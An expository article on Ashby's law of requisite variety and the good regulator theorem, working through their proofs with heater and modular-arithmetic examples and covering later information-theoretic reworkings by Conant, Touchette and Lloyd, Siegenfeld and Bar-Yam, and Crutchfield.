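# The Law of Requisite Variety and the Good Regulator Theorem: What They Prove and How They Have Been Reworked

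## What did Ashby mean by regulation and variety?

The law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem are two mathematical results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) argued that a regulator can cancel only as much variety as it can produce. In one of his examples, a press photographer has to deal with twenty subjects that differ in lighting and distance, so the camera needs at least twenty settings for all the negatives to come out alike. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything that regulates a system as well and as simply as possible has to be a model of that system. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must model its surroundings.

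Cybernetics was an attempt to explain purposeful behaviour, such as keeping warm or staying on course, through mechanism alone. Ashby expected the field to reveal many "suggestive parallelisms between machine and brain and society", and much of the work never went beyond parallels. The law and the theorem, however, have premises and proofs, so readers can check whether the proofs support the claims people quote. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, regards the law as a very simple piece of information theory with profound consequences. The theorem is more contentious, and researchers were still repairing and replacing it in the 2020s.

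### Ashby and the homeostat

Ashby (1903–1972) studied zoology at Cambridge and medicine in London, then spent most of three decades as a psychiatrist and research pathologist, largely in English mental hospitals. He worked on the problem of how a nervous system made of ordinary mechanism could come to behave adaptively. In *Biography*, his daughter Jill Ashby dates the start of his private journal about the brain to May 1928, when he was still a medical student. He kept it until March 1972, when he had reached page 7189.

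Ashby's first answer was a machine called the homeostat, which he and an assistant built from four surplus Royal Air Force bomb control units. It first worked on 16 March 1948. Each unit passed current to the others. When the current in a unit went out of bounds, that unit switched to another setting at random, and the switching continued until the whole machine settled down. Ashby called this property ultrastability, and the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby* describes the homeostat as its first mechanical demonstration.

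Ashby set out the theory behind the machine in *Design for a Brain* (1952), which he revised substantially for the second edition of 1960. In the later edition he made the sweeping claim that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one moves towards states of equilibrium. Shalizi objects that some chaotic systems never settle, though he thinks Ashby was right about something important. Between the two editions, Ashby published *An Introduction to Cybernetics* for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who knew no mathematics beyond elementary algebra. He put the law of requisite variety at the centre of its last part. According to Jill Ashby, he had noted the need for variety in his journal in October 1952 and had a proof by the following February. From 1961 to 1970 he worked at the Biological Computer Laboratory, which the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster directed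 at the University of Illinois. He wrote the paper with Roger Conant, an information engineer at the same university, at the end of that period.

### Regulation as a game

Ashby used "regulation" to mean keeping an outcome within limits despite disturbances. One of his examples is a water bath whose temperature has to stay between 36 and 37 degrees while people pour in cold water or leave a door open. He reduced all such cases to a game played on a table. The disturbance, D, first selects a row. The regulator, R, then selects a column in response to that row. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome, Z.

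A heated room makes a convenient example. Suppose that the weather comes in three kinds, that the heater has three settings, and that the room ends up at these temperatures:

| Weather (D) | Heater high | Heater low | Heater off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard frost | 20° | 14° | 8° |
| Cool day | 26° | 20° | 14° |
| Mild day | 32° | 26° | 20° |

If the aim is 20 degrees, the regulator can always achieve it by setting the heater to high in a frost, low on a cool day and off on a mild one. A policy is a rule of this kind, which assigns a response to each thing the regulator may observe. If the aim were 14 degrees, no policy would always achieve it, because none of the settings produces 14 on a mild day. If the heater jams at "low", the room goes through 14, 20 and 26 degrees as the weather changes, so all the outdoor variation reappears indoors. Ashby treated the table as the external world, which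 the regulator cannot change. Some tables allow complete control and others allow very little. The law of requisite variety is a counting result about what even the best policy can achieve on tables of a certain type.

Unlike the regulator in this game, a household thermostat usually measures the room and not the weather, so it can respond only after the room's temperature has begun to change. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive, because some variation in the outcome must remain for the regulator to react to. A regulator that observes the cause of the change can in principle regulate perfectly. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in its skin detect the cold, and the cow generates extra heat before its blood starts to cool.

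The 1970 paper uses a slightly richer scheme, which its authors took from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). It has five parts:

- Z, the set of all events that may occur, good and bad;
- G, the good events within Z, which effective regulation secures;
- R, the events in the regulator;
- S, the events in the rest of the system;
- D, the disturbances, which act on S and so tend to drive the outcome out of G.

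Conant and Ashby illustrate regulation with a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. D covers the angle of the bird's approach, the hunter's posture at that moment, the wind and the light. S covers the dynamics of the bird and gun, R consists of the relevant variables in the hunter's brain, and G is the set of events in which the shot hits. The hunter regulates well if, for every value of D, the events in R and S together produce an event in G.

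Three functions express this exactly. The function φ gives the state of the system that each disturbance produces, ρ gives the regulator's response to that disturbance, and ψ gives the outcome of each pairing of response and state. R is a good regulator if ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) lies in G for every disturbance d. This definition doesn't require numbers, smooth curves or even a notion of distance between outcomes.

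The later scheme differs from the 1956 game mainly by adding S, the system's own state, between the disturbance and the outcome. In the game, the system is just the table, and the disturbance picks a row directly. For the heated room, D would be the weather, S the rate at which the room loses heat, R the heater setting, Z the temperature and G the range around 20 degrees. The good regulator theorem needs S because it concerns the relation between R and S.

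### Variety, entropy and information

Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinct elements in a set. A string of twelve letters made up of a's, b's and c's has a variety of three. He often expressed variety in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of this number, so a pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. Logarithms allow varieties that would be multiplied to be added instead. If a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) and his wife can tell the sexes apart (1 bit), together they can distinguish sixteen classes (4 bits).

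A set's variety depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Ashby concluded that one may have to specify the observer's powers of discrimination to define a set's variety, because variety is not a property of the set alone.

Counting ignores how often each possibility occurs. Claude Shannon's entropy takes this into account. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

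H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, although its variety is still two, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. When all possibilities are equally likely, entropy equals logarithmic variety.

The remaining measures concern what one quantity reveals about another. Take a telegraph line that carries 0s and 1s equally often and garbles one symbol in a hundred. Before anything arrives, the chance that the sender chose a 1 is one half. Once a 1 has arrived, the chance is 99 in 100. This revised distribution, 0.99 for a 1 and 0.01 for a 0, is the posterior, and its entropy is 0.081 bits. The average entropy of the posterior over everything that might arrive is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y), where X is the symbol sent and Y the symbol received. Here it is also 0.081 bits, because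 the receiver is left equally uncertain by a 0 and by a 1. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty has fallen:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1.000 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits.

These are the figures that Ashby gives for the part of each bit that noise destroys and the part that gets through.

Ashby used the same ideas to describe a good regulator as one that blocks the flow of information from D to Z. Suppose that a buyer tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances. The buyer cannot tell from the better bath's temperature record what happened during the day. Similarly, a person in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell whether it is hot outside. A regulator can block information passively, as a tortoise's shell does, or actively, like a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch every movement of the opponent's blade.

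An active regulator has to take in information about the disturbance to keep that information out of the outcome. In the heated room, if the three kinds of weather are equally likely, D has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Under the winning policy, the heater setting reveals the weather completely, so I(D;R) is 1.58 bits, and the room stays at 20 degrees, so I(D;Z) is zero. If the heater is jammed, I(D;R) is zero and I(D;Z) is 1.58 bits.

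Entropy also provides a measure of success. Conant and Ashby considered three measures: whether the outcome always falls in G, whether its average squared deviation is small, and whether H(Z) is small. They chose the third and defined regulation as successful when it makes H(Z) as low as possible. Entropy applies even to outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. But its formula does not include G, so a room that stays at 8 degrees all winter has the same entropy, zero, as one that stays at 20.

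The 1970 proof relies heavily on the fact that entropy always falls when two probabilities become more unequal and the others stay the same. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.49 bits. Moving 0.1 from the least likely outcome to the middle one gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The least likely outcome's term in the entropy sum falls by 0.132, from 0.464 to 0.332, while the middle outcome's term rises by only 0.008, from 0.521 to 0.529. The total entropy drops to 1.36 bits.

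The same happens with any other numbers, because the curve −p log₂ p is concave, meaning that its slope decreases as p grows. Moving a little probability from a smaller share to a larger one therefore lowers the smaller share's term by more than it raises the larger share's. Concavity also ensures that the entropy of a mixture of distributions is never below the average of their entropies. For example, two policies that each hold a room at a constant temperature, one at 18 degrees and the other at 20, both give an entropy of zero, but a regulator that tosses a fair coin each day to choose between them gives an entropy of one bit.

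### Models and homomorphisms

Ashby approached the remaining notion, that of a model, through isomorphism, which roughly means sameness of pattern. Two machines are isomorphic if giving each state of one a distinct new label turns its table of behaviour into the other's. A spring-driven wheel turning in liquid and a suitable electrical circuit can be isomorphic. If their insides were covered, no one could tell them apart by testing their inputs and outputs.

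A homomorphism is a looser relation, in which several states of the original may share one label. For example, labelling whole numbers "even" or "odd" discards nearly everything about them but preserves multiplication. Multiplying 3 by 4 gives 12, which is even, and multiplying the labels "odd" and "even" also gives "even". In symbols, h(x × y) = h(x) × h(y) for all whole numbers x and y, where h is the function that assigns the labels. The image is coarser than the original, but its labels are enough to work out whether a product is even.

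Only some ways of lumping things together have this property. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a machine with five states, in which a leads to e, b stays at b, c leads to a, d leads to b, and e stays at e. An observer who cannot tell a from d, or b from e, still sees a predictable machine with three states: {a, d} always leads to {b, e}, c always leads to {a, d}, and {b, e} stays where it is. If another observer lumps a, b and c together, that group sometimes leads to itself and sometimes to the group {d, e}. This grouping destroys the pattern, so the result is not a homomorphic image of the machine.

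Ashby's definition of a model builds on this. Models are seldom isomorphic with the things they represent. A tin mouse can be a model of a living mouse if one ignores the tin in one and the protein in the other, so that some simplification of the toy is isomorphic with some simplification of the animal. The less drastic the simplifications, the better the model. The most drastic simplification merges all of a thing's states into one, and an observer can report only that the thing persists. Ashby asked his readers, as an exercise, to what degree the Rock of Gibraltar is a model of the brain, and at this lowest level the two do match. Calling one thing a model of another therefore claims very little until one specifies which structure they share. Conant and Ashby acknowledged in 1970 that there seemed to be as many definitions of isomorphism as of model, and that adjusting the definitions could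 make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title.

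## What does the law of requisite variety prove?

Ashby's game can use any table, but very little is true of all tables. With some, the regulator has almost nothing to do. In one of Ashby's examples, with five disturbances and four responses, the response γ produces the winning outcome against each of the first four disturbances. If the fifth never comes up, the regulator can play γ every time without knowing which disturbance occurred. Ashby set such tables aside as too easy to be interesting and kept those in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. The law of requisite variety depends on this distinct-outcomes condition.

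The heated room meets the condition, because no temperature appears twice under the same heater setting. The condition applies to each column separately, so 20 degrees can appear in all three. The regulator can succeed only because the same outcome appears in different columns.

### The counting bound

Suppose a table has r rows, one for each disturbance, and c columns, one for each response. A policy assigns one response to each disturbance, so by the pigeonhole principle at least one response is assigned to r/c or more disturbances. By the distinct-outcomes condition, disturbances that share a response all lead to different outcomes, so there are at least r/c different outcomes.

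Ashby's own proof goes down the table row by row, with the regulator marking one entry in each row and trying to keep to the same outcome. No outcome appears twice in a column, so the regulator needs a new column for each row. If the table has c columns, the regulator has used them all after c rows and must mark a different outcome in the next row.

If V_D, V_R and V_Z are the varieties of the disturbance, the response and the outcome, measured as logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

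V_Z ≥ V_D − V_R.

Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator with one response allows as many outcomes as there are disturbances. With two responses it can at best halve that number, and with three it can at best cut it to a third. Ashby's slogan for the law was "variety can destroy variety". Springer reprinted his 1958 paper devoted to the law in 1991 as *Requisite Variety and Its Implications*.

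A small arithmetic game illustrates the bound. The disturbance D is a whole number from 0 to 5, the response R is either 0 or 3, and the outcome Z is the remainder when D + R is divided by 6.

| Disturbance (D) | Outcome if R = 0 | Outcome if R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

Each column contains six different outcomes, so the condition holds, and the bound is 6/2 = 3. The regulator can reach this bound by responding with 0 to disturbances 0, 1 and 2, and with 3 to disturbances 3, 4 and 5. The only outcomes are then 0, 1 and 2, and no policy that uses these two responses can produce fewer.

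The regulator cannot always reach the bound. Suppose that it gains a third response, 1. The bound falls to two outcomes, but the regulator still cannot get below three, so the extra response adds to its variety without reducing the number of outcomes. To manage with two, it would have to turn three disturbances into each outcome. It can turn disturbances 0, 3 and 5 into outcome 0, but it cannot turn the remaining disturbances, 1, 2 and 4, into a single outcome. Every other choice of first outcome fails in the same way. If the regulator's three responses were 0, 2 and 4 instead, it could reach the bound by turning every even disturbance into 0 and every odd one into 1.

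Ashby illustrated the law with a table of nine disturbances and three responses, for which the lower bound is three outcomes. The best policy on that table produces five, because the table includes five disturbances of which no two can lead to the same outcome. Ashby acknowledged in his proof that changing the response might not be enough to keep the outcome the same. He wanted only the least variety possible in the most favourable case.

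The game also covers regulation in which several things go wrong at once because, as Ashby pointed out, a disturbance can have any number of components. A cyclist who has to cope with both traffic and gusts of wind faces one compound disturbance, with a row in the table for every combination of the two. If the system itself behaves erratically, one can count the source of the erratic behaviour as part of D. Both steps add rows to the table, so neither makes regulation easier.

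### The entropy form

Ashby gave a second proof in terms of entropy, for regulation that goes on continually. A shorter modern derivation uses an identity that Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, a paper on extending the law to quantum systems, also rely on. If D and R together fix Z, and the distinct-outcomes condition holds, then

H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

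The first step holds because learning the response cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the outcome. The second step uses the condition. Once the response is known, each disturbance produces exactly one outcome and each outcome comes from at most one disturbance, so the uncertainty about the outcome equals the uncertainty about the disturbance. The third step is the definition of mutual information.

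Mutual information also equals H(R) − H(R|D). If the response is a function of the disturbance, H(R|D) is zero, and the result becomes

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R),

which has the same shape as the counting law. In the arithmetical game with equally likely disturbances, H(D) is 2.585 bits. The best policy uses its two responses equally often, so H(R) is 1 bit. The three outcomes are equally likely too, which makes H(Z) 1.585 bits, exactly the minimum.

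H(R) depends on how often the regulator makes each response, so a response it never uses adds nothing. Suppose the regulator answers 3 only when the disturbance is 5, and 0 otherwise. It still has two responses, but H(R) falls to 0.65 bits and the minimum for H(Z) rises to 1.93 bits. The actual H(Z) is 2.25 bits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper about what it means to control an AI system or lose control of it, makes the same distinction between intrinsic variety, what a system can do, and effective variety, what it will do. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law.

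Perfect regulation requires H(Z) to be zero, and then I(D;R) must equal H(D). Anyone who saw a perfect regulator's responses could work out every disturbance from them, if the condition holds. Ashby used this to explain why animals have sensitive skins and a curiosity that brings in more variety than they immediately need, even though they survive by keeping disturbances away from their vital processes. He argued that variety entering through the regulator as information can cancel variety that would otherwise arrive through the environment as harm.

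### Variety that achieves nothing

The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for successful regulation, as Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) point out in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*. In the arithmetical game, a regulator can waste its variety in several ways.

A regulator can ignore the disturbance. If it tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 3, H(R) is 1 bit, as before, but I(D;R) is zero. All six outcomes remain equally likely, so H(Z) stays at 2.585 bits. The simpler inequality, H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R), still holds, but it gives a minimum of 1.585 bits, which this regulator cannot reach. One of Ashby's examples of restricted regulation is a driver who cannot see clearly through a rain-covered windscreen. The driver can turn the wheel freely but has too little information to know when to turn it.

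The regulator can also make responses that have no effect. If the responses are 0 and 6 instead of 0 and 3, the two columns of the table are identical, because adding 6 doesn't change the remainder. All six outcomes will then occur even if the regulator follows the disturbance faithfully. Ashby's list includes an example of this, a stuck rudder.

Finally, a regulator can observe the disturbance and have responses that affect the outcome, yet choose the wrong ones. Suppose it responds with 0 to disturbances 0 and 3, and with 3 to all the others. Its response is a function of the disturbance, and both H(R) and I(D;R) are 0.918 bits. But the outcomes are 0, 4, 5, 3, 1 and 2, so they vary as much as the disturbances did. Similarly, a thermostat with crossed wires, which heats a warm room and lets a cold one cool, has as much variety and information as a working one. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*,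 an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, therefore adds a separate requirement that the regulator know which action suits each disturbance.

The waste has an exact measure. The only inequality in the derivation was its first step, and the difference between H(Z) and H(Z|R) is I(Z;R), so

H(Z) = H(D) − I(D;R) + I(Z;R).

A regulator gets the full benefit of its information about the disturbance only if the outcome is independent of its response. Under the best policy, the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely whichever response the regulator chose. Under the bad policy, the response was 0 if the outcome is 0 or 3, and 3 otherwise. The mutual information between outcome and response, I(Z;R), is then 0.918 bits, which cancels the whole benefit.

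Some regulators fail for reasons that have little to do with how many responses they have. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a heating system too weak for a blizzard as lacking requisite variety. But a weak heater may have more settings than a powerful one. In Ashby's game, the weak heater fails because the row for "blizzard" contains no acceptable temperature. Adding settings within the same range would increase its variety but wouldn't help.

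### Shannon's correction channel

Ashby claimed an exact relation between his law and the tenth theorem in Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon imagined a noisy line and an observer who can see both what the sender transmits and what arrives. The observer sends corrections to the receiver over a separate channel, and the theorem gives the capacity that channel needs.

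The corrections need H(X|Y) bits per symbol, which is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the symbol sent. On the telegraph line that garbles one symbol in a hundred, a thousand symbols per second would need only 81 bits of corrections per second. This is enough because the symbols are only 0s and 1s, so the observer needs to report only where the errors are. A series of "right" and "wrong" marks, with one "wrong" in a hundred, has an entropy of about 0.081 bits per mark.

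To show that less will not do, Shannon used much the same algebra as Ashby. Call the correction signal W. Learning W cannot remove more uncertainty than W itself contains, so

H(X|Y,W) ≥ H(X|Y) − H(W).

If H(W) is smaller than H(X|Y), some uncertainty about the message remains, and the receiver will still make errors. In Ashby's version, the noise becomes the disturbance and the correction channel becomes the regulator, R. The message is the constant that R is meant to "transmit", so its entropy is zero. Ashby concluded that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

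This reading let Ashby set his readers numerical exercises. In one, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each with a variety of a million bits a day in its manoeuvres. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. He therefore receives at most 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is ten million, so he cannot regulate completely. Even with perfect intelligence he could not, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. However, the calculation assumes that every difference between enemy manoeuvres matters to the outcome. If thousands of manoeuvres call for the same reply, he may need to receive and send far fewer bits.

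Klaus Krippendorff's dictionary entry on the theorem, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, goes further than Ashby by calling the theorem an isomorph of the law. That is too strong, because Shannon proved both that a correction channel needs a capacity of at least H(X|Y) and that this capacity is sufficient, and only the first result has a counterpart in Ashby. With that capacity, if the observer encodes long stretches of corrections together, the receiver can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. Ashby's law offers no such assurance, as his table of nine disturbances shows. His regulator has to act through a table that it cannot change, whereas Shannon's receiver can combine the message and the corrections in any way that works.

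### When one response is enough

Having proved the law for tables without repetition, Ashby returned to the others. Suppose that an outcome can appear up to k times in a column. One outcome can then cover at most k rows in each column, and kc rows in the whole table, so the number of outcomes is at least r/(kc). In logarithms,

V_Z ≥ V_D − V_R − log k.

Ashby's printed formula has "log V_R", which must be a slip, since V_R is already a logarithm. The entropy form gains a similar term. If H(Z|R) can be up to K bits less than H(D|R), then H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R) − K for a regulator whose response is a function of the disturbance. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls K buffering, which covers passive protection such as a tortoise's shell.

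The table with the convenient γ is a good check on the corrected bound. The winning outcome appears four times in the γ column, so k is 4. If the regulator always plays γ, the bound is 5/4, so there must be at least two outcomes, and there are exactly two. The uncorrected law would have required at least five.

In the extreme case, the regulator needs no variety. If the arithmetical game uses multiplication instead of addition, so that Z = (D × R) mod 6, a regulator that always responds with 0 produces the outcome 0 for every disturbance. Regulation is perfect, although the response carries no information about the disturbance. The corrected law permits this, since k is 6 and the bound is a single outcome. But without the distinct-outcomes condition, the law no longer implies that a good regulator needs variety. Whether a real regulator needs variety therefore depends mostly on whether its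 table meets that condition, or comes close to it.

Popular versions of the law tend to omit the condition that different environmental states require different responses. According to *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of one of Ashby's papers, many references to the law distort it or have hardly any connection with what he wrote. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) first presents the law as a rule that a control system must match its environment in number of states. It then explains that the proof assumes each environmental state needs a different system state, and gives reasons why this may be false. For example, a large system may not need to respond to a microscopic change in its environment. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam include the condition in their statement of the law, which says that a system must be at least as complex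 as any set of environmental behaviours that require distinct responses.

### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that the law is "a limited tautology" and not generally applicable. He thought people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when designing controllers.

Ashby conceded that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and that no new device could overthrow it, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square but three cannot. A footnote in *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) also calls it a mathematical theorem, not a physical law. Ashby thought its simplest forms were so obvious that they were hardly worth stating, and that it became useful only in systems too large for intuition.

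The law of requisite variety is a tautology only in the sense that every theorem is one, because its conclusion follows from its premises. It would be a more serious flaw if the premise already contained the conclusion, as it nearly does in some paraphrases. These assume that every disturbance needs its own response, which immediately implies that the regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby's premise describes what happens when the response stays fixed, not what the regulator needs. One still has to prove that c responses can reduce the number of outcomes to r/c at best, although the proof takes only a few lines.

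Dewhurst's "limited" is better supported. Shells, thick walls and constant columns contradict the unconditional slogan, and the term K accommodates them but makes the law harder to test. Suppose a heater with two settings keeps a room steady against a hundred equally likely kinds of weather. A defender of the law can always reply that K must have been at least 5.6 bits. If one infers K from the regulator's success in this way, the inequality rules nothing out. It gives a definite prediction only if one works out from the table, before observing the regulator, how much variety the system absorbs by itself.

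He is also right to warn that a designer who believes that only variety can destroy variety will look for more sensors and more heater settings. Ashby's game encourages this, because the table is fixed before play begins. But engineers can often change the table, for example by insulating a room, which may be cheaper than giving its heater more settings.

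## How far does the law of requisite variety reach?

In Ashby's game, the regulator responds to the disturbance itself, but an error-controlled regulator, such as a thermostat, responds only to the disturbance's effects. In a 1969 paper on the information that regulation requires, Roger Conant showed that error control conserves the information flowing from D to Z, so H(Z) can never fall to zero. Cause-controlled regulators, which sense the disturbance directly, have no such limit. Conant and Ashby summarised Conant's result in 1970.

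### Errors and causes

Error control has this limit at least where the distinct-outcomes condition holds. If each response depends only on earlier outcomes, anyone who knows the policy and the full record of outcomes can work out every response. They can then work out each disturbance from the response and its outcome. The record of outcomes therefore has at least as much entropy as the record of disturbances, whatever the policy.

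Error control can still make the outcome steadier if the disturbances follow a pattern. In the game where Z is the remainder when D + R is divided by 6, suppose the regulator can choose any response from 0 to 5 and D stays the same for a hundred rounds. The regulator plays 0 in the first round, learns D from the outcome, and brings the outcome to 0 in the other 99. The record of outcomes still contains all 2.585 bits of D's entropy, but only the first outcome varies. Integral control, a form of feedback that removes steady errors, also relies on the disturbance persisting. If D takes a fresh random value in every round, earlier outcomes don't help predict the next disturbance, so error control achieves nothing.

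In Conant and Ashby's example, a cow's skin detects cold air before its blood cools, and an error-controlled centre in its brain also generates more heat if the blood does cool. In cold air, a sensitive recorder in the brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, so Conant and Ashby concluded that the error-controlled reflex is only a reserve. The reserve is still useful, because the rise is itself a small error and a regulator that senses only causes cannot detect the errors it makes.

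### What a bit of information is worth

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a more general bound. A system starts in an uncertain state S, the regulator makes a response R, and the two produce a later state, the outcome Z. There is no separate disturbance, because the regulator's task is to remove the uncertainty about S. In open-loop control, the response doesn't depend on the state. A hand brake, for example, works the same way whatever the car is doing. In closed-loop control, the regulator first gathers information about S. The bound is

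H(S) − H(Z) ≤ ΔH_open + I(S;R),

where ΔH_open is the most entropy that any one response can remove when the regulator applies it without looking. Each bit of information therefore adds at most one bit to what open-loop control can do.

Suppose S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the regulator can either leave it alone or flip it. If the regulator can't observe S, neither response reduces the entropy, because the outcome is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so ΔH_open is zero. A regulator that observes S can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which makes the outcome always 0. It uses one bit of information about S to remove one bit of entropy.

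With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the regulator gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty from the outcome. But a regulator can also gather information without reducing uncertainty. If S is 1 only one time in ten, a regulator that follows the same sensor gathers 0.21 bits and removes none, because the sensor's errors make the outcome as uncertain as S was.

The proof has the same structure as the entropy form of Ashby's law. After an observation, the posterior has average entropy H(S|R). Each response is then an open-loop action on that posterior and can reduce its entropy by at most ΔH_open, so H(Z|R) ≥ H(S|R) − ΔH_open. Since H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R), we also have H(Z) ≥ H(S|R) − ΔH_open, and subtracting both sides from H(S) gives the bound.

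Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), specified that ΔH_open is a maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the system's actual one. An example shows why the maximum is needed. A marble is equally likely to lie in any of four dips on a tray with a hole in the middle. One lever rolls a marble from dip 1 or 2 into the hole, and another does the same for dips 3 and 4. Without looking, the regulator can cut the entropy only from 2 bits to 1.5. If it knows which pair of dips the marble is in, it can always get the marble into the hole, which removes both bits. One bit of information has therefore improved the result by 1.5 bits. The bound still holds, because a lever removes a full bit when the marble is equally likely to be in dip 1 or dip 2, which makes ΔH_open equal to 1.

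The ΔH_open term removes the need for Ashby's distinct-outcomes condition. If every response, held fixed, sends different states to different outcomes, then ΔH_open is zero and the bound becomes H(Z) ≥ H(S) − I(S;R), which is Ashby's law with S in place of D. If some response sends several states to the same outcome, ΔH_open is positive. In the one-bit example, a third response that always sets the state to 0 would remove the whole bit of uncertainty, even if the regulator had no information about the state. ΔH_open has the same role as K, the buffering term in Principia Cybernetica Web's version of the law, but its value depends on the available responses, not on the regulator's success.

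The term can also be negative, when every available response makes matters worse. Touchette and Lloyd tested this case on the logistic map, x_{n+1} = r·x_n(1 − x_n), which produces chaotic sequences for some values of r. The regulator makes small changes to r to keep x near a target. Around r = 3.78, each step stretches a small uncertainty in x by a factor of about 1.5, so the regulator can keep x within a given interval only if its sensor locates x within an interval about two-thirds as wide. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the regulator never did better than this limit. It came close when the sensor rounded its readings, but fell well short when the sensor added random noise.

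All these results measure success by entropy alone, which is a weakness because a room steady at 8 degrees counts as well regulated. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions, a broad class of measures that can penalise temperatures that are too low.

### Variety at the right scale

Ashby's law compares total variety, and a system can have enough of it but too little coordination. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in the published version of their paper on scale-dependent complexity, give the example of two people who cannot cooperate. Each can move many small objects, but they cannot move a couch together because their variety, though large enough in total, is at the wrong scale.

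To express this, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam divide both the system and its environment into corresponding components. They count states of the environment as distinct only if they require different responses, and a system matches its environment if each component's state determines the state of its counterpart. They then replace the single total with a profile that gives the complexity at each scale. Complexity at scale 1 is the entropy of the whole. For larger scales, they split the set of components in two, then split one of the resulting parts, and so on. Each split adds one to the scale, and the complexity at that scale is the mutual information between the two new parts.

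With two rooms and two heaters, there is only one split. If each room needs heat half the time, the profiles are:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms that need heat independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Rooms that always need heat together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Heaters that switch independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Heaters that share one switch | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Under the multi-scale law, a system that matches its environment has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale, however one splits the components. Heaters that switch independently have enough total variety for rooms that always need heat together, so they pass Ashby's test. They fail at scale 2, and in practice they would often heat one room and not the other. The shared switch fails at scale 1 when the rooms' needs are independent. Each row adds up to 2 bits because the total over all scales always equals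 the sum of the components' separate entropies, so more coordination means less independent variation.

The profile describes how the parts of a system behave, so an engineer cannot work it out from a wiring diagram without also knowing the environment. Two unconnected heaters will switch together if each follows its own room's thermometer and the rooms cool together. Like Ashby's law, the multi-scale law is only a necessary condition. Heaters on one switch that come on whenever both rooms are warm would satisfy it at both scales, even though they heat the rooms at the wrong time.

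### Structure in place of variety

Variety also doesn't reflect the order of disturbances in time. Suppose a coin toss sets one disturbance to 0 or 1 every minute, while another alternates between 0 and 1 each minute. At a randomly chosen minute, each has an entropy of one bit. But a regulator that learns of each disturbance too late to respond can't counter the random one, though it can anticipate the alternating one by remembering its last value.

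The physicist James Crutchfield proposed a measure that separates the two cases. His *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on Conant and Ashby's paper, reinterprets their work in light of later research on chaos, information and computation, and replaces variety with structural complexity. *Primordial Evolution in the Finitary Process Soup* (2007) defines structural complexity as the least memory, on average, that optimal prediction requires. This is zero for the coin, because memory doesn't help to predict it, and one bit for the alternating disturbance.

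A result from physics supports the idea. *Leveraging Environmental Correlations* (Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield, 2016) studies "information ratchets", theoretical devices that read a sequence of symbols, rewrite it, and thereby turn heat into work. The average work per symbol cannot exceed k_B·T·ln 2 × (h′ − h), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and h and h′ are the entropy rates of the input and output. An entropy rate is the uncertainty that remains about each symbol once all the earlier ones are known.

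The symbols of an alternating sequence look completely random when taken singly, but the sequence has an entropy rate of zero, so the bound allows a ratchet to get work from it. Boyd and colleagues showed that a ratchet needs memory to exploit such patterns. For inputs without correlations, ratchets with no memory do best among those with finitely many states. Even the best finite ratchets do not reach the bound.

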